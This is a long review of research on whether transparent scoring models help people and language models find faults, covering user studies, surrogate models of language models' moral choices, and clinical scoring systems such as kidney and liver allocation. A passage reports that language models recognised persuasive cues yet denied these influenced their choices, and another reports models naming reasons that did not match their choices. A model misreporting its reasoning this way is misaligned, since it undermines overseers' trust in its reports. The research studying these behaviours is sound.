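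The fourth experiment tested overload more directly. Participants no longer guessed the model's prediction, which removed that source of anchoring, but the gap remained. A random half of them saw a message in red pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These participants corrected the model more, and among them the gap disappeared for the apartment from the earlier experiments. For an even more unusual apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, a smaller gap may have remained (p = 0.101).

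These results fit the overload account, as does a later analysis of the first two experiments, which found that people who saw all eight weights did worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating prices. But the fourth experiment used only the two-feature version, and two weights are not much to take in. Another possibility is that the weights made the price look justified. A person who sees that the model adds $350,000 for each of three bathrooms knows how it reached the price and may stop asking whether the price makes sense. The red message would have countered this too, because it also asked people to consider the unusual layout.

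The two accounts suggest different remedies. If the weights distract doctors, a hospital could hide them until a doctor asks for them, as the researchers propose. If the weights make bad scores look reasonable, they may mislead the doctor whenever they appear, so it would be better to have the doctor rank the patients before seeing any score. The researchers also recommend a version of this, along with automatic warnings about unusual cases, but they leave testing all these ideas to later experiments.

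### Teachers and property professionals

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It’s Just Not That Simple*, compared transparent and opaque models on two public policy tasks. One was to predict which Portuguese students would fail their final year, so that schools could offer them tutoring. The other was to predict which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide where to inspect. The participants were 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property.

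Each person used one transparent model, either a linear model or a decision tree, and one opaque model, a random forest with or without SHAP explanations. They predicted each model's output for one student or house and named the feature that most affected its outputs overall. People did about equally well with transparent and opaque models at both tasks (p-values from 0.087 to 0.296). They rated the transparent models as more confusing.

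People had particular trouble reading the trees. Of the 76 people who saw the housing tree, 30 named one feature as the most important, 24 named another and 20 a third. Of the 84 who saw the linear model, 71 named the same one. Many people who saw a tree picked the feature in its first question or at one of its ends, although the instructions had told them which features mattered most. A feature that appears further down a tree, in several branches, can affect more decisions than the feature in the first question, even though it is natural to read the first question as the most important.

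Bell and colleagues also blame information overload, since the opaque model without SHAP came with the least to read. However, the comparison favored opaque models more than it appears to, because everyone received a list of the most important features, whatever the model. A teacher can also often predict that a model will flag a student with poor grades without understanding the model. The researchers add that the question about features confused some people, who tried to answer it for the particular student or house they were shown.

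None of these models contained a deliberate fault for people to find. But before the survey, the researchers looked at what their early housing models relied on across all the houses, and found that postcodes were always the most important features. They removed the postcodes, partly because participants might not know the areas, and partly because postcodes in the United States correlate strongly with race. As a proxy for race, they could reproduce redlining, the illegal practice of disadvantaging people by neighbourhood.

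### Checking a case and auditing a model

In both studies, the people who built the models found a weakness by inspecting them, while the participants dealt with one apartment, house or student at a time. Someone checking a single case asks only whether the model is right about that patient, whereas someone auditing the model looks for patients it would get wrong and can invent as many hypothetical ones as they like.

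A doctor who uses the kidney formula checks its scores one patient at a time. Most scores will look sensible, and the fault may matter only for an unusual patient who arrives when the doctor is busy. Similarly, people in the first apartment experiment saw 20 ordinary apartments before the two odd ones. An auditor who reads the formula's weight on dependents can consider how it would score a patient with five dependents before any such patient arrives. Correcting the weight then changes the score of every patient with dependents, while the doctor's correction helps only one patient.

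The apartment experiments are therefore better evidence about doctors using a model than about auditors inspecting one. The participants had to estimate what the apartment was worth, not find what was wrong with the model, so a person could have spotted the bad weight and still failed to lower their estimate enough. They were also lay people who had never used the model before. Because they were estimating prices, they had a rough sense of when a number was too high, which a doctor does not have for a priority score of 2.4.

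How far the result applies to other models also depends on the kind of fault. In the bathroom example, the fault is in how the model uses a factor, because it counts every extra bathroom equally and people would not. The kidney formula does the same with dependents, and a doctor who sees 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 written out might well accept it. But if the hospital has ruled that dependents must not count at all, the term for dependents is wrong on every patient's sheet, and a doctor who knows the rule does not need an unusual case to notice it. Showing the weights would probably help with that kind of fault, though none of these experiments tested it.

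Auditors can also have difficulty with transparent models. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) examines models that add up the results of many if-then rules. Each rule is easy to read, but several can apply to the same case, with some raising the score and others lowering it. For example, one rule might add a point for patients who have waited at least three years, while another subtracts half a point for those who have waited at least five. An auditor who reads only the first rule will think that a longer wait always helps.

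### Data scientists looking for planted faults

Data scientists are closer to auditors. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six had an additive model with plots of its curves, and five had an opaque model with SHAP explanations. The researchers had built in six problems that data scientists had described in earlier interviews. For example, they changed the recorded age to 38 for a tenth of the people with high incomes, as if someone had filled in missing ages with the average. The model then predicted unusually high incomes at age 38, which appeared as a spike in the plot.

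The researchers also asked about the relevant feature each time, and they counted any expression of confusion or suspicion as success. Even so, people caught fewer than three of the six problems on average:

| Problem | People who noticed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Data from 1994 may no longer apply | 10 |
| Twenty wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Missing ages filled in with 38 | 4 |
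| Two features record the same fact about education | 3 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| One type of employer appears under three names | 1 |

The two problems that most people caught are ones an experienced person could raise without studying the plots. Seven people raised no concern about the spike at 38, though it was easy to see in the plot. One person who used the additive model remarked, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The plot made a bad result look explained, as the bathroom weight may also have done.

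Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw plots in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice a suspicion about the data or the model, and they rated it just as ready for use. Across the whole survey, only 18% of people rated the model's readiness low.

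People read the additive model's plots more accurately than the SHAP plots and found them less demanding. When the names were in the wrong places, they were also more sceptical of the model than people who saw SHAP. But even with training materials, only 2% of those surveyed could accurately explain what the vertical scale on the single-feature plots meant. People who had worked with machine learning for longer read the plots better and were more reluctant to deploy the model. *NODE-GAM* (2021) cites an earlier study by Tan and colleagues, which found that additive models helped people discover more patterns than decision trees did.

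The researchers did not plant any moral faults, but some people raised moral points unprompted. One objected to marital status as the strongest predictor of income and asked whether a lender should favour married applicants. Another thought the top features looked reasonable and so was satisfied that ethnicity and gender had little influence, although one of those features could be a proxy for either. A third, who saw the rearranged names, wrote that being white indicates a high income, "which makes actual sense". All three were looking at SHAP plots, so their remarks do not show how people would judge a transparent model.

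### Language models as auditors

If people overlook a model's faults, a program might look for them instead. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke. Four were readable (logistic regressions and additive models), and four were boosted trees or neural networks. They then made 24 copies, each with one fault. Some underestimated the risk for a group of patients, some treated a known danger sign as lowering the risk, and others had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point. These are all medical faults, but the first two would also be moral faults if a hospital used the predictions to decide who gets treated first.

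GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audited every model three times. It could see only the models' predictions for patients it made up, not their weights. It found the planted fault in 69 of 72 attempts and nearly always listed it first. A short program written for the task found all 24 faults, but the people who wrote it knew which kinds to look for. GPT-6 Astra had similar but weaker help, because its instructions described the kinds of problem to report.

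The language model missed only one fault, in a logistic regression where the researchers had reversed the effect of visuospatial disorder, a symptom of stroke that makes recovery less likely. The fault was a minus sign in front of a single weight. The language model's descriptions of the logistic regressions matched them almost perfectly, so its description of this one probably included the minus sign without flagging it as an error. If so, it failed in much the same way as the data scientists who saw the spike at 38.

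The language model also raised many false or trivial alarms. Of the 1,089 reported problems that the researchers could check, 60% failed a test set in advance, mostly because the problem was real but small. About 15% were not found in the model at all. The language model reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of models without a planted fault. Liu and Yang therefore suggest having a program check each report before a person reads it.

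The audits worked about as well on neural networks as on readable models, which weakens the case that auditing requires transparency. Reading the model itself may matter more for other faults. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026), a language model with access to the weights of small neural networks identified the broken rule in 16 of 18 cases. Without the weights, it named the same rule as the most likely failure on all three attempts.

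### The untested case of moral faults

A limited search for experiments from 2025 and 2026 found none that measured whether people notice a moral fault hidden in a linear model or decision tree. Several recent studies address related questions. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people who predicted demand for rental bikes made slightly smaller errors on average if they had seen how the model worked (108.75 against 115.90). They may have done better because they learned what affects demand, and the study did not test whether people could find mistakes in the model.

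In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), Baer, Zhang and colleagues showed 200 people explanations that were between 55% and 100% correct. Less correct explanations did not always leave people with a worse understanding. This complicates Rudin's argument against imperfect explanations. A wrong explanation can still mislead, but people may gain less from a perfectly faithful one than she assumes.

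Lie detection is the task closest to a legal one. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who had advice from a model that was right 90% of the time were right only 76% of the time. They knew how accurate and how confident the model was, but could not read its weights. They lost accuracy by overruling good advice. A study of moral faults would also have to measure how often people overrule a model that is right, because a person who objects to every model will catch every fault.

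Researchers could fill the gap with methods that these studies already use. They could give hospital staff a written rule, such as "dependents must not count", and a kidney model that either breaks the rule or follows it. Some participants would see the model's weights, and others could only test it on invented patients, as Liu and Yang's language model did. Some of the faulty models would include dependents openly, and others would include only a proxy, such as the family health insurance plan. Without a written rule, researchers couldn't tell whether a participant who left the 0.5 weight alone had missed it or thought that dependents should count.

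## Linear models and trees applied to language models' moral choices

A language model takes text rather than a fixed list of features, so nobody can check it the way the committee checked the kidney formula. A hospital could describe the same patient to it in a table, a letter or a story. Researchers have responded in three ways. Some fit a linear model or tree to a language model's choices and use it as a surrogate. Others ask the language model only narrow questions and use a readable rule to combine its answers. A few have trained networks small enough to examine directly.

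### Measuring the effect of one fact

The method for fitting a surrogate comes from choice experiments on people:

1. Choose the features and write a template that turns them into text.
2. Generate many dilemmas in which the features vary at random.
3. Put each dilemma to the language model, ideally several times and with the two options in both orders.
4. Discard any replies that don't pick an option.
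5. Calculate how much each feature affects the choice.
6. Test the result on dilemmas that played no part in the calculation.

For step 5, many studies report an average marginal component effect. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) gives the Moral Machine's definition, which is the probability of sparing characters who have an attribute minus the probability of sparing characters who have the opposite one, averaged over everything else in the dilemma. Among Moral Machine participants, the effect of being young was 0.49, which means that they spared the young about 75% of the time when choosing between a young group and an old one.

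Suppose a researcher asks a language model 300 questions about kidneys. Each offers a patient with dependents and a patient without, and the researcher varies which of them has waited longer. The numbers are fictional:

| Who has waited longer | Questions | Chose the patient with dependents |
|---|---|---|
| The patient with dependents | 100 | 96 |
| Neither | 100 | 80 |
| The patient without dependents | 100 | 40 |

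The language model chooses the patient with dependents 216 times out of 300 (72%) and the other patient 28% of the time. The average effect of having dependents is therefore 0.72 − 0.28 = 0.44.

This figure depends on the mix of questions. If the patient without dependents had waited longer in 200 of the questions, and the other two rows had 50 each, the same language model would choose the patient with dependents 48 + 40 + 80 = 168 times, or 56% of the time. The average effect would fall to 0.12, and an auditor might conclude that dependents hardly matter. In both datasets, a logistic regression finds that having dependents multiplies the odds of getting the kidney by 4 and having waited longer multiplies them by 6. Auditors should look at the regression weights as well as the averages.

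*MoCa* (2023) lists the assumptions behind such averages, including that earlier questions do not affect later answers and that the features vary at random. Starting a new conversation for every question satisfies the first assumption. *Who Gets the Kidney?* instead kept earlier answers in the conversation, because the people in the original studies could remember theirs, and ran a separate test without the earlier answers.

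### Language models in the Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) applied this method to four language models. Zaim bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended it to 52, most of which answered 10,000 or 50,000 dilemmas each. Most favoured people over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as people do. Other effects were much stronger than people's, or had the opposite sign:

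| Language model | Preference | Model's effect | People's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | People over pets | Above 0.9 | 0.6 |
| GPT-3.5 (later versions) | Young over old | About 0 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Fit over unfit | About −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 001 | Pedestrians over passengers | −0.7 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 002 | Pedestrians over passengers | 0.7 | 0.1 |

A reader can spot the negative signs as easily as a minus sign in the kidney formula. But the two versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash had opposite preferences, so a surrogate fitted to the first would have predicted the second's choices badly. Researchers have to repeat the experiment whenever a developer updates the model. All the models in this table are now old.

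In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) tested 75 configurations of language models on 5,000 or 10,000 dilemmas each. For each configuration, he combined the nine effects into a single distance from the effects found in people. This distance was about 21% smaller for each tenfold increase in model size, though he relied on published estimates for the sizes of proprietary models.

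A single distance is of little use for debugging. On the preference for pedestrians, models with effects of 0.7 and −0.5 are equally far from people's 0.1, but they need opposite corrections. A smaller distance also doesn't always mean a better model. People in the Moral Machine favoured characters of higher social status, with an effect of about 0.3. A language model that ignored status would be further from people on this preference, though many would consider that an improvement.

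### Kidneys and other scarce treatments

*Who Gets the Kidney?* gave nine language models the 28 comparisons from Freedman and colleagues' kidney study, 30 times each. The models agreed with people about the two best and two worst patient profiles. For the other profiles, people generally prioritized age over drinking, while many of the models did the reverse. Regardless of the patients' other traits, two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 chose the one who rarely drank.

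A tree can describe such behaviour with a single rule that gives the kidney to the younger patient. Readers of this surrogate can see that no difference in health or drinking will outweigh age. In a separate set of 14 comparisons, Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer dependents when the patients were otherwise alike, while most people favoured patients with more.

These findings did not hold in a slightly different dilemma. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) presented two patients who needed a kidney and differed only in that one had a history of heavy drinking, drug use or smoking. It tested 12 language models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, and allowed them to choose between the patients at random. In the human study it adapted, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the patient without the history. Models with extended reasoning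 did so 9.4% of the time, and models without it did so 24.7% of the time. Most of the models' other answers were to choose at random. The models rated patients about as responsible for their behaviour as people did, with an average of 4.43 out of 5 against 4.42, but rated it less fair than people did to let that behaviour decide who gets the kidney.

The models in *Who Gets the Kidney?* favoured lighter drinkers and hardly ever chose a coin flip when they could, so a surrogate fitted to their answers would have made different predictions. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the contrast to their scenario, in which the patients are otherwise identical and their behaviour has the same medical effects. Rewording the random option as a coin flip did not change their result. They also tested newer models, which may account for part of the difference.

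The features in a surrogate can describe the decision-maker instead of the patients. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) matched each choice to an ethical value, such as equal distribution or benefit to the patient, and used logistic regression to estimate how the choice of value depended on who was making the decision.

### How closely a surrogate matches

A surrogate's fidelity is usually the share of new cases in which it gives the same answer as the system it describes. This differs from accuracy, since a surrogate that perfectly matches a biased model has perfect fidelity.

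Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, measured fidelity for four families of language models, each in two settings. The choices were between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, which are not moral dilemmas in themselves, but the method would be the same for patients. Each option had four attributes rated low, medium or high, and their surrogate was

log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

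Each d is A's level on an attribute minus B's, and each β is a weight. The constant β₀ captures any tendency to choose whichever option is labelled A. Each theme and setting has its own surrogate, with weights fitted to 4,800 answers and tested on another 1,200. The surrogates matched 80.4% of the test answers.

The language models also had to name the attribute that mattered most, and their answers matched the attribute with the largest contribution in the surrogate only 61% of the time. Part of this gap arises because the count includes cases where the surrogate predicted the wrong choice. The surrogate's main attribute always supports the choice it predicts, so a language model that chose differently will rarely name that attribute. If every match came from a correct prediction, the rate among correct predictions would be about 76%. In the remaining mismatches, the language model may have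 misreported its reason or the surrogate may have the wrong weights. Freedman and Toni do not treat their surrogate as the truth about how the model decides.

They describe a more direct check, setting one attribute to "medium" for both options and asking again. If the surrogate weights the attributes correctly, removing a difference with a large contribution should change more choices than removing one with a small contribution. An auditor who plans to rely on a surrogate's weights needs this kind of check, because agreement on choices doesn't show that the weights are right. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studied openly available language models as stand-ins for closed ones, likewise found that models could agree in their predictions without agreeing on which parts of the input mattered.

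A surrogate fitted only to final judgments also leaves out what people and models think before reaching them. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) compared how people and models judged whistleblowers. They could judge a whistleblower's character similarly but view the motives differently, a failure of process alignment that can't be detected from the judgments alone.

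### What a surrogate can miss

A linear surrogate misses any effect that depends on a combination of features unless someone adds a term for that combination. Suppose a language model favours mothers over childless women but childless men over fathers. Given 100 pairs of women and 100 pairs of men, with one parent in each pair, it chooses the mother 70 times and the father 30 times.

Altogether, the model chooses the parent in 100 of 200 pairs, so the average effect of having dependents is zero and a linear surrogate gives dependents no weight. An auditor who read the surrogate would conclude that dependents don't matter, when having them makes the model more likely to choose a woman and less likely to choose a man. A small tree that splits on sex first would reveal the problem. The surrogate's overall fidelity might not reveal it if waiting time or life years settled most of the cases. Auditors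 can't simply add every combination of features to the linear model. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* points out that a straightforward coding of the Moral Machine produces more than 11,000 combinations of three features.

A surrogate can also miss the effect of wording, because it has weights only for the facts that the researcher chose to vary. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked five families of language models which of two groups to save from death. The groups differed in size and in one other respect, such as gender, wealth or nationality. Adding a short cue, such as a sentence stating the user's preference for one group, shifted the share of choices by 15 percentage points on average. Repeating the questions without a cue shifted it by only 1.1 points.

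In 44.4% of the cases where a model had shown no clear preference between two groups on the plain questions, cues moved it significantly further towards one group than towards the other. In such a case, a surrogate fitted to the plain questions would give gender, for example, almost no weight, and would not show that users could push the model more easily towards saving men than towards saving women. Cues backfired in 17.7% of the significant effects, moving the model away from the group they favoured. When Blandfort and colleagues asked the models about a sample of backfires, including some from a second test, the models usually recognised the cue but denied that it had affected their choice.

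*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that four models' verdicts stayed fairly stable when researchers made superficial changes to a story, but not when they changed its point of view. Models can also react too little to changes that matter to people. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), people thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while language models rated the two campaigns about the same.

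Even perfect fidelity shows only that a surrogate matches the model on the kinds of case a researcher has tested. Without extended reasoning, the Claude Haiku model in Hosseini and colleagues' study chose at random in every kidney and lung cancer trial. A surrogate whose only rule was "choose at random" would have matched it perfectly. But in 85% of the hip replacement trials, where smoking made recovery harder but had not caused the disease, the same model gave the treatment to the patient with no history of smoking.

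### Repairing the language model

Editing a surrogate does not change the language model. A developer who finds a fault therefore has to change the model's instructions or train it further, then repeat the experiment to see whether the change worked and what else it affected.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* trained four open models on 3,960 choices made by 132 people. Training raised the best model, Qwen 3 14B, from 58% to 77% accuracy in predicting the same people's later choices. In a version that allowed coin flips, the trained models began to flip coins as people did, but more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had made a choice.

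A decision tree fitted to the same data predicted 78% of the choices in the version without coin flips. So when a few features already describe the patients, a hospital may gain nothing by asking a language model to choose. If it uses the tree instead, any correction to the tree takes effect at once. A language model is more useful when the facts arrive as text, such as a doctor's letter, and someone has to turn them into features.

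### Readable rules over a language model's judgments

OpenAI used this division of labour to train chatbots. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wanted a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests politely without refusing harmless ones. They broke their policy into short statements about a reply, such as that it contains an apology or that it criticises the user's values. A language model, the grader, estimated the probability that each statement was true. A linear model then combined the grades:

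total reward = ordinary reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Each φ is a grade, or a summary of several grades, and each w is a weight. The ordinary reward came from an opaque model trained on people's ratings of helpfulness. A program took a couple of minutes on a laptop to choose weights that would score replies following the policy higher than replies breaking it. Training then pushed the chatbot towards replies with a high total.

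Researchers judged that this chatbot answered 97% of harmless requests, while a chatbot trained on people's safety ratings answered 85%. The first chatbot was slightly less safe, because about 3% of its replies contained forbidden material and none of the other chatbot's did.

A person can read and change the weights in this formula, but the grades still come from an opaque model. On 518 replies that the researchers labelled by hand, the smallest grader graded about 44% of the statements correctly and the largest about 94%. The formula used 15 statements for requests that the chatbot should firmly refuse. If errors were independent, a grader that is right 94% of the time would grade all 15 correctly for about 40% of replies, though many of the errors would not change the ranking.

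Errors that follow a pattern are more serious. Suppose a hospital gives a point to patients who will have someone to care for them after the operation, and a language model estimates the probability of this from a doctor's letter. The model gives 0.9 if the letter says a husband or wife has promised to help, and 0.5 if a friend has made the same promise. A patient who relies on a friend then scores 0.4 points lower than one who relies on a spouse, and the formula contains no term for marriage that an auditor could find and delete. The weight of one point may be what the hospital wants, but the model's probability estimates are wrong.

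*Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) reports other grading faults. When the researchers asked a Llama 3 model for scores between 0 and 1, it mostly returned 0, 0.5 or 1, which made replies hard to tell apart. Some rules were also irrelevant to the conversation, such as an animal protection rule applied to a question about cybercrime. The researchers reduced the problem by subtracting the grader's probability of answering "no" from its probability of answering "yes".

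An auditor can look for faults in grading by running a choice experiment on the grader, such as replacing "wife" with "friend" in the hospital letters and comparing the grades. This should be easier than auditing a whole moral decision, because there is often a correct grade for a narrow statement. Mu and colleagues also found that language models classify replies more accurately when they judge one specific statement at a time than when they apply a long policy. But they warn that their method suits behaviour that people can describe in explicit, easily judged statements. "The letter names a carer" meets that condition, but a formula that included "The patient deserves a kidney" would leave the moral decision to the language model.

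Tests can miss a grader's faults if they use the same grader as the training. Mu and colleagues used many of the same statements in training and in their automatic tests, and they acknowledge that this could produce correlated errors. If the grader fails to detect some kind of insulting language, the training will not remove it and the tests will not show it. This is one reason they also had people judge the replies.

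Their formula shapes the chatbot only during training, so changing a weight would not affect the chatbot's behavior until they trained it again. The hospital's formula decides each case directly, so a corrected weight would apply to the next patient.

### A small network built to be studied

The small transformer in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* is simpler than a language model because its input is a count of 23 types of character, such as doctors, children and criminals, in each of two groups, rather than text. It reached 77% accuracy on 1.7 million Moral Machine dilemmas held out of training. A slightly larger version reached 77.5%, but the researchers preferred the smaller one because it was easier to analyse.

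The researchers ran the network on 20,000 invented dilemmas and used linear regression to estimate how each character affected its choices. Including a pregnant woman in a group raised the probability of sparing that group by about 12 percentage points, and including a criminal lowered it by about 10. These estimates are the easiest results in the paper to interpret, and the regression used only the network's inputs and outputs.

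The researchers then examined the network's two layers. They associated the bias against criminals mainly with the first layer and the preference for people over animals mainly with the second. These associations are correlations between a layer's activity and the biased choices, so they suggest where to look for a bias but do not prove that changing the layer would remove it.

They tested more directly whether a group of neurons affected the network's choices. They gave each type of character a weight, based on the network's choices, and added up the weights on each side of a dilemma. In 92.1% of cases, the network chose the side that these sums predicted. Always predicting the more common answer would have been right 77.7% of the time. Their method had identified 45 of the 256 neurons in one part of the second layer as computing the sum. When they switched those neurons off, agreement fell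 only to 90.8%. Switching off 45 random neurons had almost no effect, so the identified neurons do contribute, but most of the calculation evidently continues without them.

The paper concludes that transparency and predictive power are compatible in moral choices. This conclusion would be more convincing if the researchers had compared the network with a linear model or a tree fitted to the same dilemmas. Since a weighted sum reproduces 92% of the network's choices, a linear model might have predicted people's choices almost as well. The researchers also propose removing the bias against criminals by adjusting the part of the network where they located it, but did not try this. With a linear model, they could have set the weight on criminals to zero and counted how many decisions changed.

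## Scoring systems in medicine and welfare: faults found and missed

Hospitals and public authorities have used linear and additive models on people for decades, and some had serious faults. Four well-documented examples are a model of pneumonia risk, the equations that estimate kidney function, the score that allocates livers in the United Kingdom, and a model that Amsterdam built to check welfare applications.

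### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project in the mid-1990s to predict each pneumonia patient's risk of death, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing would score 0.5.

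The project also tried a program that learns if-then rules, which was less accurate but easy to read. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, it learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. When the team asked the doctors about this, the doctors regarded asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia but thought the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

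The rule that asthma lowers risk was accurate for past patients, but using it to decide admissions would be dangerous. Suppose a hospital admits anyone with a predicted risk of at least 8%, and a patient's other features give a risk of 10%. In a logistic regression, a weight of −0.5 on asthma would lower the prediction to 6.3%. The hospital would then send the patient home without the care that had kept past asthma patients' risk low.

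Measuring accuracy on past patients would not have revealed this fault, because those patients had received the same care. A model that treats asthma as protective should predict their deaths slightly better than a repaired one. Caruana (2022) says in a talk that the unrepaired model is a good one for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

The project's logistic regression also had a negative weight on asthma, which the team could change to zero or a positive number. The team could also have repaired the neural networks by retraining them without asthma patients, removing the asthma feature, or altering the recorded outcomes of asthma patients. But the team had found the asthma pattern in the rules, and it did not know what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have survived more often because they received aggressive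 treatment. The team therefore chose logistic regression over the networks.

Reading revealed the fault before the networks could affect any patient, but it may not have been the only way to find it. Caruana and colleagues infer that the networks learned the asthma pattern, but they don't describe a test. A tester who thought of asthma could have found the pattern by changing that one feature.

### What the first readers missed

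Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. The model had a term for each of 46 features and for ten pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and the repair was again to delete or redraw the term.

The model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect this is because these patients, like those with asthma, may get earlier and more aggressive care. Members of the original project had not recognised either problem, although they knew that asthma looked protective and understood why. Caruana later added heart disease and an obstructed airway to the list.

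Some of the curves revealed oddities in the data. The heart rate curve was flat between 40 and 120, and the researchers found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Staff had apparently entered zero whenever the rate was normal, and 91% of patients had a zero recorded. The age curve had a small jump at 86. It may be an artefact, but the researchers also suggest that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently. If so, the jump reflects a moral decision that doctors were already making, perhaps without realising it.

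A reader can look through 56 terms in an afternoon. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. In the paper, they showed only the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients. This can explain a prediction to a doctor, but it can't rule out another fault like the one with asthma.

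For large models, they suggest sorting the terms by importance. The choice of measure matters a good deal for finding moral faults. If importance means how much removing a term lowers accuracy, a term for a rare disease will rank near the bottom, however much it harms the few patients who have the disease. The same term would rank much higher under another of their measures, the most that a term can add to or subtract from any patient's risk. They recommend combining several measures.

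### The race factor in kidney equations

Doctors usually estimate kidney function from the level of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood. An equation combines the creatinine level with the patient's age and sex to give an estimated filtration rate, or eGFR. A widely used American equation from 1999 also raised the estimate for Black patients, and its 2009 successor did so by multiplying their estimates by 1.159. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so this factor works like the weight on a yes-or-no feature in a linear model.

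The factor came from research data in which Black participants had, on average, higher measured kidney function than other people with the same creatinine, age and sex. Critics objected that race is a social category and a poor guide to any one person's body. They also pointed out that a higher estimate can delay treatment.

Adjusting eGFR, an estimate of kidney function, for race can delay when a Black patient starts accumulating waiting time for a kidney transplant. In the United States, an adult who has not started dialysis can begin to accumulate time once their eGFR is 20 or lower. If two patients have identical blood tests and an eGFR of 18 before any adjustment for race, the one who isn't Black qualifies. The Black patient's adjusted estimate is 18 × 1.159 = 20.9, so that patient has to wait until the unadjusted figure falls to about 17.3. If the unadjusted figure falls by two points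 a year, a Black patient starts accumulating time about 16 months after it reaches 20, the point at which a patient who isn't Black would qualify.

The race factor was openly included in the published equation, and many laboratories printed two results on the same report, one for Black patients and one for everyone else. A few hospitals began dropping it in 2017. In 2021, 22 years after the first of the two earlier equations appeared, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation without race.

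Much of the delay came from disagreement over whether the factor was a fault. Its defenders saw it as a correction that made the estimates more accurate. Without it, the old equation would on average underestimate Black patients' kidney function, and doctors might then withhold a useful drug or give too low a dose. Both sides could read the number in the equation, but that did not settle whether removing it would do more harm than keeping it.

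The disagreement also affected the choice of fix. Deleting the factor would have given everyone the estimate that the old equation gave to patients who weren't Black. The task force instead recommended an equation that researchers had refitted without race as a variable. Its estimates tend to be somewhat too low for Black patients and somewhat too high for others. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, makes the estimates more accurate for both groups.

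The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets American transplant policy, barred race-based estimates in 2022. Changing the equation did not restore the waiting time that patients had already lost, so from January 2023 the network also required transplant hospitals to identify Black patients who would have qualified earlier under a race-neutral equation and apply to have their waiting time corrected. Thousands of patients moved up the list as a result.

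The simple equation made the correction easier, because anyone with an old creatinine result could work out what the estimate should have been. A hospital could have done the same with an opaque model if it had kept a copy. Both corrections depend on old medical records, so neither is possible for a patient who had no blood test at the time.

### Cancer in the UK liver score

The United Kingdom has offered livers from dead donors on a national basis since 2018. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* explains that the scheme aims to place each liver with the patient most likely to benefit. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body responsible, expected it to increase the years of life gained from transplants and to reduce deaths on the waiting list. The ranking depends on the Transplant Benefit Score:

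score = predicted survival with this liver − predicted survival without a transplant

Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the matching score uses 28 facts about the donor and the patient. People can examine the coefficients of the regression models that produce its predictions, but the researchers consider the score as a whole too complex for a doctor or patient to hold in mind.

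The designers had data on patients with liver cancer from one source and on other patients from another, so they fitted separate models to the two groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these formulas predict how many days a patient will survive without a transplant:

- No cancer: 900 − 100 × severity
- Cancer: 1,000 − 80 × severity

The two formulas predict that a patient with a severity of 5 will live 400 days without cancer and 600 days with it. The longer prediction lowers the benefit of a transplant by 200 days, so cancer pushes the patient down the list. A reader can find this fault only by putting the same patient through both formulas, because each looks sensible in predicting less time for sicker patients and neither has a suspicious term for cancer.

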